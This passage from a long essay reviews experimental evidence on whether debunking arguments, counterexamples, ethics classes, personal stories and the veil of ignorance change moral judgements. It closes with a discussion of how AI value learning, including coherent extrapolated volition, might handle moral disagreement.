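A person can accept that one of her moral intuitions has a dubious origin and still judge as she did before. The most direct test of whether people revise such judgements is the second experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012). They told 142 people from a Harvard study pool about Julie and Mark, then gave them either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. Some people rated the siblings' behaviour immediately, while others had two minutes to think first.

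### An argument from evolution

*Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, a Czech report by Herec, Sýkora and colleagues on an attempt to repeat the experiment, reprints both arguments in English. The strong argument is a short debunking argument, much like Greene's about Joe and Jane. Disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent the birth of children who were less likely to survive, but Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, so this evolutionary reason does not apply to them. Any disgust that readers feel therefore "cannot be sufficient justification for judging their behavior to be morally wrong".

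The weak argument is that making love is the ultimate expression of love, so there would be more love in the world if more brothers and sisters did it, and that siblings who don't want to should try it at least once.

The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one among people who had two minutes to think, but which argument people read made no difference among those who answered immediately. This interaction between argument and time was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

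Even if this result were reliable, it wouldn't show that learning where disgust came from changed anyone's mind. The strong argument combines a claim about the origin of disgust, a reminder that Julie could not have conceived, and a conclusion about what disgust can justify. The reminder is an ordinary factual argument, and it alone could have persuaded someone who objected only because of the risk of birth defects.

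Paxton and his colleagues also had no group that read the story without an argument. With two minutes to think, people may have noticed how bad the weak argument was and judged the siblings more harshly, while the strong argument had no effect. Herec and colleagues expected extra time to make the strong argument more persuasive and the weak one less persuasive.

### Two replications

For their first replication, Herec and colleagues translated the story and both arguments into Czech. They surveyed 347 Czech and Slovak students at Masaryk University in Brno, who answered on their phones after lectures. The researchers had committed to their analysis in advance and aimed for a sample large enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original. Students rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

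| Average rating | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Answered after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The strong argument's advantage was about the same without the wait (0.15 points) as with it (0.14 points). Neither the argument nor the extra time had a statistically significant effect. A rough calculation from these figures puts the strong argument's true advantage between −0.2 and 0.5 points, so the experiment is consistent with a small effect of the argument, but not a large one.

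A student who found the strong argument convincing and had no other view about the siblings might reasonably have chosen 4, for neither acceptable nor unacceptable. But only 14 of the 173 students who read the strong argument chose 4, compared with 16 of the 174 who read the weak one. About 79% of those who read the strong argument still rated the behaviour as unacceptable to some degree, compared with 82% of those who read the weak one.

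In the second replication, with 717 students, Herec and colleagues (2022) found that the strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but the effect was very small. Time to reconsider did not change this effect. The two replications had more than seven times as many participants combined as the original, and neither found the interaction between argument strength and time to reconsider that Paxton and his colleagues had reported.

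Herec and colleagues suggest why the first replication might have produced a different result from the original. The students in Brno found the siblings' behaviour much less acceptable than the Harvard participants had, perhaps because they were less liberal, and people with firm opinions are hard to move. Some may also have been reluctant to call incest acceptable with other students nearby, although the researchers had asked them to leave empty seats between them. These explanations would limit how far the failure generalises, but the original result would still rest on a single small experiment.

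Oktar and colleagues go too far in citing the replications as evidence that intuition drives moral judgement, because students could have had good reasons to be unimpressed by the strong argument. It deals only with the risk of conceiving a child, so someone who expects the siblings to suffer emotionally can accept all of it and still condemn them. The researchers in the first replication asked students for a rating but not their reasons, so they couldn't tell students with this objection from those who ignored the argument. They recommend that future researchers ask people to explain their answers.

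### What people do with time to think

Paxton and his colleagues assumed that people who have to wait will use the time to consider the argument, which is doubtful. Greene's model implies that reasoning favours cost-benefit judgements, which is also doubtful. If it does, the wait should also make people more willing to accept a harmless act that disgusts them.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 published results from 14,003 people who judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The experimenters had tried to change how much people reasoned, for example by distracting them or limiting their time. On average, people supported the sacrifice more when they reasoned more, as Greene's model predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant.

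What people think about may matter more than how long they think. In three experiments reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023), participants who thought about reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms than those who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions, however long they took. Thinking about reasons had no reliable effect on the weight they gave to consequences.

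Some students in Brno may therefore have spent their two minutes thinking of reasons for the rule against incest. That reflection would have strengthened their first answer. Others may have just waited for the time to run out.

### Which origins people count against a belief

An argument from origins can also fail because people don't see the origin as a problem. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations* (2020), Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo described a man called Michael who learns of a scientific explanation for one of his beliefs, and asked people whether he should become more or less confident in it. The beliefs were scientific, religious or moral. The two moral beliefs were that it is wrong to kill an innocent person and that it is wrong to kill animals for food.

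In each experiment, different people read different explanations. The table gives the average advice on a scale from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more confident).

| Experiment | What Michael learns about the source of his belief | Advised change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brain region linked to true beliefs | 1.36 |
| 1 | Brain region linked to beliefs on that subject | 0.83 |
| 1 | Brain region linked to false beliefs | −0.40 |
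| 2 | Brain region working normally | 0.75 |
| 2 | Brain region working abnormally | −0.06 |
| 3 | Normal brain activity, genes, thinking or childhood | 0.34 |
| 3 | Abnormal brain activity, genes, thinking or childhood | −0.17 |
| 4 | Brain system doing what it evolved to do | 0.39 |
| 4 | Brain system with a defect | −0.45 |

People evidently don't think a belief is suspect merely because science can explain it. They advised Michael to lose confidence in his belief when they had a specific reason to think its source was unreliable or defective. Without such a reason, they generally took the explanation as support for the belief.

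Some of this support was unwarranted. In the second experiment, participants read that activity in the brain region was unrelated to whether a belief was true, but they still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that people treat proper functioning as a sign of truth.

In the fourth experiment, which was about belief in God, people advised more confidence if Michael's brain activity came from a system doing what it had evolved to do, and less if it came from a defect. Whether the activity was common or rare made no difference to their advice.

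This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to change moral views with facts about evolution. Many participants seem to have reasoned in the opposite direction from Street and Joyce, taking the fact that a system was doing what it evolved to do as a sign that the beliefs it produced were true. Someone who thinks like this could read that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding and conclude that her own disgust is working properly. The strong argument adds that Julie and Mark ran no risk of conceiving, which is meant to block that conclusion, but a reader could easily miss why this matters. The fourth experiment didn't include moral beliefs, so this explanation of the failure in Brno is a guess. The second and third experiments give it some support, because normal explanations had similar effects on moral, religious and scientific beliefs.

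Moral beliefs did stand out in the first experiment, where participants didn't think Michael should lose confidence in them even when he learned that the brain region was linked to false beliefs. This may be sensible, since a man who thinks murder is wrong has better grounds for his belief than activity in some part of his brain. But only 58 participants read about the unreliable region, and the researchers divided them at random among the three subjects, so the finding rests on perhaps 20 people who considered a moral belief.

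In the third experiment, people also predicted how they would change their own beliefs. They expected to become more confident in a belief they held if it had a normal explanation, and expected an abnormal explanation to make less difference. They also expected to become more confident if the opposing belief had an abnormal explanation. So people may be more willing to use facts about origins against their opponents than against themselves.

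The fifth experiment partly supports this suspicion. Plunkett and colleagues told 539 participants about a discovery concerning the brains of either people who believe in God or people who don't, then asked how far they accepted it, whether schools should teach it and whether it should be replicated first. Atheists were more sceptical when the discovery linked atheism to abnormal rather than normal brain activity, and when it linked belief in God to normal rather than abnormal activity. Among people who believed in God, the differences were in the expected directions but not significant. So at least some people are more critical of an account of a belief's origin when it threatens their side, as they are with evidence about the death penalty.

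Participants in these experiments advised an invented man, Michael, or predicted what they themselves would do. None of them had to revise a moral judgement. Their advice shows which origins ordinary people consider good reasons to doubt a belief, but people might not follow the same advice when the belief is their own.

### A semester of moral philosophy

Oktar and colleagues studied people who did change their views. They asked 137 students in an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 students who weren't taking it, to judge moral controversies on a 7-point scale at the start and end of a semester. The researchers analysed 12 of these controversies, including abortion, euthanasia, eating meat and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, and measured how far each judgement moved in either direction.

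On average, the philosophy students' judgements moved 0.26 points further than the other students' did. That is modest when a judgement can move up to 6 points, but the average includes some students who switched sides, which was also more common among the philosophy students. The students had chosen their own courses, so those who chose philosophy might have been easier to persuade. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between the groups at the start, in moral views or in traits such as open-mindedness.

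Students also rated how much they based each judgement on intuition or emotion, and how much on deliberation or analysis. Over the semester, the philosophy students came to rely less on intuition and more on deliberation, compared with the other students. Only the fall in reliance on intuition predicted how much their views changed. The students whose views changed most had relied heavily on intuition at the start and hardly at all at the end.

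Oktar and colleagues conclude that teachers may be able to change students' moral views by giving them reasons to doubt their intuitive reactions. This would support the claim that facts about origins change minds, because a debunking argument is one such reason. But the link between relying less on intuition and changing one's view was weak. At face value, a student whose reliance on intuition fell by one point changed her view by only 0.04 points more than a student whose reliance stayed the same. The link was stronger for students who began with a strong intuition.

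The change of view could also have come first. Suppose a student begins the semester thinking that eating meat is fine, based only on a feeling, and then finds an argument against it convincing. At the end, she would report relying less on intuition than before, because her new view is based on the argument. But we would then expect her to report more deliberation too, and increases in deliberation did not predict changes of view. So this explanation is incomplete at best, though the data can't rule it out.

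Students can also come to doubt an intuition without learning anything about its origin. The course presented arguments and thought experiments on both sides of each issue, and a student might find that her intuitions about two cases conflict and trust both less. The researchers didn't investigate which parts of the course changed students' views. Students might also have copied one another or the instructor, but views on meat and luxuries, which changed most, became more divided over the semester, and the instructor kept his own views private.

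One part of the study came closer to testing the effect of learning about causes. In weekly discussions, the researchers had half of the philosophy students reflect on how intuition can bias judgement, while the other half reflected on that week's course content. If learning why intuitions go wrong is what changes moral views, the first group should have changed more, but the exercise had largely no effect.

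With fewer than 70 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers say that either the exercise didn't work or the study was too small to show that it did. The exercise also gave a general warning about bias and didn't explain where a particular intuition came from, so a student could agree that intuitions are often biased and still assume that hers about abortion is an exception. The exercise is still better evidence than the correlation about teaching people to distrust intuition, because the researchers decided who would do it, but it doesn't support the idea that such teaching works.

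### What a better test would need

An adequate test has to separate the effect of learning where a response came from from the effect of learning facts about the act. In the formula used for Ana and Boris, a reminder about contraception lowers the estimated probability of harm, while an argument about origins is meant to lower c, the condemnation that remains when a person expects no harm. Boris condemned the act at 81 when he put the probability of harm at 0.1, and 80 of those points were c. If he then read about the origin of his disgust and his condemnation fell to 41 while his estimate of harm stayed at 0.1, his c would have halved. If his estimate of harm had also changed, the experimenter couldn't attribute the whole fall to what he read about the origin.

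The experimenter would therefore need at least four groups. The first would read only the story. The second would also read about the origin of the disgust, and the third would read the story, the origin and why that origin makes the disgust a poor guide in this case. The fourth would read the story and a reminder about contraception. Everyone would then say how likely they thought harm was, what other objections they had and whether they believed what they had read.

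People have some reason to doubt the account in the strong argument, since the evidence for an evolved aversion to incest is mixed. A better study would compare pushing a man off a footbridge with dropping him through a trapdoor, because the effect of personal force on these judgements is well established. Participants could judge both cases, learn why people judge them differently, and judge them again.

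A good test would also check whether people revise their judgements only when they should. Some participants could read the same account of how disgust evolved and then judge siblings who used no contraception. The evolutionary reason for the disgust applies fully to that couple, so the account gives no ground for condemning them less. If condemnation fell as much as it did for Julie and Mark, people would be responding to the scientific tone or to what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. A plausible but false account of an origin would be another useful comparison, provided the experimenter told participants the truth afterwards.

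The test would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)².

In the first Czech replication, the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.5. To detect a difference of half a point, an experimenter would need 16 × (1.5/0.5)², or 144, people in each group. To detect a difference of 0.15 points, the strong argument's effect in that study, she would need 16 × (1.5/0.15)², or 1,600, in each group. Testing whether time to think changes the argument's effect by 0.15 points would take about four times the total for those two groups, or nearly 13,000 people.

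An effect that small would hardly matter in practice unless it lasted or grew. The experimenter should ask again after some weeks, because Bohm's students drifted back towards their old opinions about the death penalty even after a month of classes. She should also measure feelings separately from verdicts. In the footbridge and trapdoor cases, she should count how many people change either answer to match the other.

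## Other ways in which moral responses change

Learning where an intuition comes from rarely seems to change a moral judgement, but it could still be the best method if the others work even less well. People also revise moral views when they notice a contradiction, hear an argument about the act itself, listen to somebody's story, or imagine being in another position, and whole populations have changed their views over decades.

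### A counterexample to a principle

In the *transplant* dilemma, a doctor can save five dying patients by killing one person and using his organs. Nearly everyone says this would be wrong. Yet most people also agree that in life-or-death situations one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. They can hold both views comfortably until they have to think about them together.

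Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, had 195 people judge six short stories online. For some, the last story was the transplant, while the others never saw it. Everyone then rated the principle about saving the most lives from 0 to 100, along with five unrelated statements. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, those who had judged the transplant agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 on their return.

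These people might have lowered their ratings only to look consistent, so in a second experiment the researchers first asked some participants about the principle several hours after they read the story. The effect was smaller but still there. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who hadn't read about the transplant would give the principle the higher rating about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

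The experiments don't show that the change lasts beyond an afternoon. The principle is also ambiguous, as Horne and colleagues acknowledge. Some people may have agreed with it without realising that "whatever is necessary" includes killing an innocent person, so the story may only have clarified for them what the principle meant.

For anyone hoping to change deep moral responses, the bigger problem is that the principle gave way and the intuition didn't. An example with invented numbers shows why this is likely. Elena is 95% sure that the transplant is wrong and 70% sure of the principle, and she has treated these as separate questions. Then she notices that they can't both be true. Three possibilities remain:

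- The transplant is wrong and the principle is false: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285.
- The transplant is acceptable and the principle is true: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035.
- The transplant is acceptable and the principle is false anyway: 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015.

These add up to 0.335. Her confidence that the transplant is wrong becomes 0.285/0.335, or 85%, while her confidence in the principle drops to 0.035/0.335, or 10%. Her confidence falls much more in the belief she was less sure of. Since people tend to be very sure of their deep moral responses, they will usually give up a general principle that conflicts with one.

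### Treating like cases alike

An intuition is more vulnerable to a conflicting intuition that is just as strong. Kumar and May rely on this kind of conflict when they compare similar cases, such as parole decisions before and after a meal. They call this method consistency reasoning and draw on earlier work by Richmond Campbell and Kumar. In another of their examples, Dana and Frank both think dog fighting is wrong. Dana tells Frank that factory farming does similar harm to the animals he eats. Frank can condemn factory farming, stop condemning dog fighting, or find a morally relevant difference. If he is much surer that dog fighting is wrong than that factory farming is acceptable, he should change his mind about factory farming.

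Dana doesn't need to know where Frank's intuitions came from, but psychology can strengthen her case if it shows that he judges the two differently only because he is used to dogs and has never met a factory-farmed pig. Peter Singer similarly argued that anyone who thinks we must save a child drowning in a nearby pond should also think we must save starving children abroad. Kumar and May cite experiments by Jay Musen which suggest that people judge these cases differently merely because the starving children are farther away.

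This account describes how people ought to reason, but Frank may not reason that way. He can always look for another difference between dogs and pigs instead of changing his mind. Horne and colleagues expect people to do this when they hold a conviction strongly, especially if they have defended it in public.

### Classes on eating meat

Researchers have tested whether an argument much like Dana's changes what people buy for lunch. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), they divided philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, then discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch a film with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same with an article by Singer arguing that people should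 give money to life-saving charities instead of spending it on luxuries.

Two of the three researchers, Singer and Cokelet, expected students to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable change, because he had found earlier that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors but report eating it about as often.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. The team obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure was 45% in the meat group and still 52% in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that it is unethical to eat factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of the charity group. The effect on purchases showed no sign of fading over the following weeks, but the receipts covered too short a period to show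 whether it lasted for months.

Only one student seems to have become a vegetarian. Most of the drop came from many students eating slightly less meat. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of the vouchers redeemed in each group were spent on meatless meals. So few vouchers were used that the groups could still differ by up to about six percentage points in either direction, so this result hardly contradicts the receipts.

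The article on charity was much less persuasive. Students who read it were no more likely than students who had studied meat to condemn luxury spending, and less likely to say they would avoid such spending. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some may have resented the challenge, or realised how much they would have to give up. So an argument, a discussion and a sympathetic teacher do not always persuade students.

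The first study left open whether the film or the teachers had made the difference, since the meat classes all had vegetarian teachers. For a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), the team recruited mostly non-vegetarian teachers and showed the film in only about half of the classes.

| | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
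| Students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 37% | 54% |
| Purchases with meat, students who saw the film | 30% | 21% |
| Purchases with meat, students who did not | 30% | 25% |
| Purchases with meat, students not in the classes | 31% | 30% |

The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions. It may have had more effect on what they bought for lunch, but only 113 students had usable receipts, and the drop in meat purchases among those who hadn't seen the film was barely significant. Students with non-vegetarian teachers cut back on meat about as much as the others.

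Students' opinions were only loosely connected to their behaviour. After the class, 20% of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 26% among students who didn't. Oktar and colleagues also found that philosophy students changed their views on meat, but they asked only about judgements, not behaviour.

Meat was also an easy target, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly because they thought students' opinions about it were varied and probably unstable. Few of these students can have had a deep moral response in favour of eating meat. They had a habit and a taste for it, and an argument may weaken a habit more easily than a moral conviction.

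### Newer evidence on meat

Jalil and colleagues tried a different argument, giving economics students in California a talk of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the first results showed that the share of meals with meat fell from 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its old level within the year. A later analysis by the same team, though, cited in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025), found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years. If the later result is right, facts about consequences can change behaviour for much longer than most experiments on persuasion suggest. But the students may have acted on the facts about health without changing any moral view.

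Hankins and colleagues ran two small experiments of their own. In one, 73% of those who watched a 42-minute film on farming and the environment used a café voucher for a vegetarian or vegan meal, against 29% of those who watched a film about energy. The difference is large, but it comes from only 39 people and one meal each. In the other, with 102 students, about 20% of those who saw a film on the environment or on ethics chose a vegan dinner, compared with nobody in the control group. Neither of these two films had a statistically significant effect when analysed separately.

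The wider research is less encouraging. In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials, the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab concluded that no message or method is a well-validated way to reduce consumption of meat and animal products. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* gives an effect size of 0.25 for trials that targeted only red and processed meat, more than three times the effect of those that targeted all animal products, but people who give up beef may eat more chicken instead.

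In *Evaluation 2*, Jan (2025) praises the meta-analysis's open data but objects that it left out small studies, often relied on guessed effect sizes and used only one outcome from each study. So the Riverside results are encouraging, but they come from one university and may not be typical.

### Exchanging personal stories

Door-to-door canvassers have had some success with a different method. In 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published an experiment on prejudice against transgender people, in which 56 canvassers visited 501 voters in Miami. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked some voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. For comparison, they talked to the other voters about recycling.

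The first group's prejudice fell by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people did between 1998 and 2012, and the effect lasted at least three months. Canvassers who weren't transgender were also effective. The result was especially welcome because a year earlier the journal *Science* had retracted a famous study of canvassing about same-sex marriage, after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in its data.

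Kalla and Broockman then tested what the stories contributed. In three further experiments, published in 2020, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect on voters' attitudes to immigrants, but those who gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories without judging the voter had an effect that lasted at least four months.

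The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. If one voter were picked at random from each group, the one who had exchanged stories would have the more favourable attitude only about 52% of the time. Later field experiments by the same researchers suggest that attitudes change mainly because voters hear about the experiences of someone from the group being discussed, and that asking voters to recall their own experiences adds little.

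This evidence supports Haidt's view that people persuade each other by triggering new intuitions. It fits less well with the AI conversations described earlier, in which models that gave many facts were the most persuasive. But the canvassers talked about groups of people whom some voters disliked, while the models mostly discussed policies. The canvassing researchers also took their last measurement months later, and most of the AI models' effect had faded after that long too.

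It is harder to say whether a story gives a voter a good reason to change her mind. If she believed that immigrants come for an easy life, a true account of one family's journey is some evidence against that belief. But one family may not be typical, and a story about a crime committed by an immigrant might move her just as far the other way. She would probably endorse the change if she felt she had come to understand something about other people's lives, but she might not if she thought she had only come to like the canvasser.

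### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The *veil of ignorance* is a way of making people think impartially by having them choose as if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman published a series of experiments on it with about 6,000 participants. In a footbridge case, for example, someone imagines having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. Her chance of dying is 5/6 if the bystander does nothing and 1/6 if he sacrifices the man on the bridge to save the other five. Most people in that position would want the sacrifice.

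After this exercise, participants morally judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and more of them approved of saving the greater number than in a control group. The exercise also affected their answers to a medical dilemma and a question about self-driving cars, and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. Thinking about probabilities without the veil, or taking other people's perspectives, did not explain the results. However, the researchers measured these choices straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effects lasted.

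Someone who accepts that moral judgements should be impartial can endorse a change made this way, but Greene's critics needn't accept that this is the right kind of impartiality. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism by assuming that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone. John Rawls, who made the veil famous, denied that they should assume this. A deontologist can also say that what each person would gamble on is irrelevant, because the man on the bridge has not agreed to the gamble.

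The same reasoning would favour killing one patient to save five in the transplant case, where Horne's participants moved away from saving the most lives. Both exercises ask people to think about a sacrifice, but they shift views in opposite directions. So an exercise that changes moral judgements may not improve them.

### Attitudes to homosexuality

Most of these experiments followed people for no more than a few months, but some of the largest moral changes take decades. In the General Social Survey, the share of American adults who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong fell from about three quarters in the late 1980s to about 40% by the mid-2010s. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015.

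Public opinion can change in this way without anyone changing their mind, if older people die and younger people with different views replace them, but this is slow. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the older generation and 70% of the younger one support same-sex marriage, and that 30% of adults are replaced over 20 years. Support would rise by 0.3 × 50, or 15 percentage points, less than half of what Gallup recorded. The sociologist Dawn Baunach separated the two processes using survey answers about same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2006. She found that generational replacement contributed, but most of the change came from people changing their views within generations.

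It is less clear why they did. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked Americans who had come to support same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds. The most common answer, given by about a third, was that they knew someone who was gay. This resembles what the canvassers did, except that the gay person was a friend or a daughter rather than a stranger at the door. But people may not know what changed their minds. Cause and effect could also run both ways, because as attitudes softened, more gay people felt able to come out, and so more Americans learned that they knew one.

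People may also have adopted the view they thought most others held. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck tested part of this idea around the time of the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. After the ruling, people thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but the researchers found no detectable change in people's own opinions. Social pressure might still change opinions, but too slowly for their study to show.

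The change can also be reversed. Gallup found support for same-sex marriage at 68% in May 2025, slightly below its peak of 71%. Among Republicans, it had fallen from 55% in 2022 to 41%. Generational replacement is far too slow to explain such a fall in three years, so either many Republicans changed their minds again or people with different views now call themselves Republicans.

### How the routes compare

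| Route | What changed | How much | How long the effect lasted | Would the person endorse the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the origin of disgust (Czech replications) | Judgement | Very little or not at all | Not tested | Yes, if she accepts that the origin makes her disgust a poor guide |
| A counterexample (Horne and colleagues) | Agreement with a principle | 0.59 to 0.79 standard deviations | At least 6 hours | Probably, since the conflict is between her own beliefs |
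| Classes on meat (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | Judgement and behaviour | Opinion: 14 to 17 percentage points; meat in larger purchases: 6 to 9 points | At least several weeks | Yes, if the argument persuaded her and not the company |
| Exchanging stories (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) | Feelings and policy views | 0.08 standard deviations | At least 4 months | Perhaps, if the story taught her something |
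| The veil of ignorance (Huang and colleagues) | Judgement and some choices | More people favoured the greater good | Not tested | Yes, if she accepts this test of impartiality |
| Social change (attitudes to same-sex marriage) | Judgement | From 27% to 68% support | Decades, with some reversal | Some would, but the causes are uncertain |

The table can't be used to rank the routes, because researchers tested them on different views and measured the results differently. A fair comparison would test one moral response, such as the condemnation of Julie and Mark, by randomly assigning people to a counterexample, an argument, a story, the veil of ignorance or an account of where the response came from. Kalla and Broockman came closest by comparing arguments with stories, but they didn't test accounts of origins.

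Even so, the evidence does not support the claim that learning about origins works better than the alternatives. Several alternatives have produced clear changes, some lasting months, while the argument from the origin of disgust has produced almost none. That argument was tested on a harder task, though. The students at Riverside had no deep moral objection to vegetarian lunches, and Horne's participants kept their intuition about the transplant.

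The shift in attitudes to homosexuality is the best evidence here that a strong, widespread moral response can change. Many Americans who called gay sex always wrong in the 1980s presumably felt disgust as well as disapproval. But the surveys recorded only their verdicts, and someone who now supports her gay neighbours' right to marry may still feel some of the old discomfort when she sees them kiss.

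## Moral disagreement in AI systems that learn human values

Many AI developers want their systems to act on human values, but few would try to write those values down as a list of rules. Instead, they use value learning, in which the system infers the values from evidence. In one widely used method, people compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. A system can also learn by observing what people do.

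*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) lists three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for AI systems that learn human values. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from people's choices. But if half the people it observes think abortion is wrong and half don't, further observation will only make it more certain that they disagree.

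When people disagree about a moral question, designers of an AI system that learns human values have at least four options. They could record people's answers as they are, correct them for factual mistakes first, or give less weight to answers that come from a dubious source, such as disgust. They could also stop asking who is right and look for terms that all sides can accept.

### One hundred people and one act

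In a hypothetical example, 100 people tell a system what they think of an act. Sixty condemn it and 40 would permit it. Eight of the 60 condemn it only because they think it injures bystanders, and they change their answer when they learn that it doesn't. The other 52 accept the correction and still condemn the act, much as Boris did. The designers then decide that this condemnation comes from disgust, which they consider a poor guide, so they give each condemning answer half weight.

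| What the system does | Condemn | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| Records the answers as they are | 60 | 40 |
| Corrects the facts | 52 | 48 |
| Corrects the facts and halves condemnation | 26 | 48 |
| Corrects the facts and halves both sides | 26 | 24 |
| Corrects the facts and halves permission | 52 | 24 |

Correcting the facts makes the majority smaller, but halving the weight of the condemning answers reverses the result. Even a much smaller discount would do so. With 52 condemning answers and 48 permissive ones, permission wins once a condemning answer counts for less than about 92% of a permissive one (48/52), and nobody can measure the reliability of an intuition that precisely. The designers could also reverse the result by halving the weight of only ten condemning answers, which would make it 47 to 48.

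Permissive answers have causes too. Some of the 48 may enjoy the act or have grown up among people who did it. If the designers halve the weight of both sides' answers, condemnation wins again, by the same proportion as with no discount. To discount only one side, they need an objection to its origin that doesn't apply equally to the other. They may judge this poorly, because people seem more willing to question the origins of their opponents' views than of their own.

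It is also unclear what half a condemnation means. Since a debunking argument is only a reason to suspend judgement, one could treat the missing 26 as people who no longer have a view. Then 26 condemn the act, 48 permit it and 26 are undecided, so neither side has a majority of the 100. A system that helps with an act unless most people condemn it would help, while one that helps only if most people permit it would refuse. Evidence about disgust won't help whoever has to choose between these rules.

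### Recording what people say

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that recording the original 60 and 40 isn't enough, though it may look neutral. "Values" can mean what people value or what is ethically right, and we can observe only what people value. The fact that most people condemn an act doesn't imply that it is wrong without an added moral premise.

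Their simplest example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from the people who talked to it on Twitter. When some of them posted racist and misogynistic remarks, Tay began making similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair learned better behavior, keeping to the right as pedestrians did, but only because its designers had given it well-behaved pedestrians to copy. If it had learned from pedestrians on a crowded New York street, it might have started jostling people.

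Designing even a large survey involves moral choices. The Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries. Its scenarios didn't mention race. Kim and colleagues point out that leaving race out was itself an ethical decision, and that it makes the answers a less accurate record of what people value, since many people are racially biased.

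A designer could reply that a survey is meant to be a fair way to decide, not a way to discover what is right. An election may likewise be fair without showing that the winner deserved to win. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on a moral claim about fairness, as Kim and colleagues would expect. They would rather start from ethical principles, such as respect for autonomy, and use observation to check whether an action satisfies them. But people disagree about principles as well as particular acts, so the designers would still have to decide whose principles to use.

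### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what people would want under better conditions. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

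Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would account for how people influence each other as they develop, since nobody forms their moral views alone. It would act where the predicted wishes agree. People's own wishes would determine which of their desires the AI considered.

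In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. Fred actually hates Steve and invented this justification. But he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Fred's desire loses its force because Fred himself objects to its origin. In the example of the 100 people, the designers used their own opinion of disgust. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would discount a woman's disgust only if she would want that after learning and thinking more. He doesn't think a causal explanation is enough to discredit a moral claim, because every moral claim comes from a human brain and so has a causal explanation.

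Yudkowsky expected the AI would often be unsure what people would want. He calls this uncertainty *spread*, and calls contradictions within a person's wishes *muddle*. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as she is now. All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about making things happen rather than preventing them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He says the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

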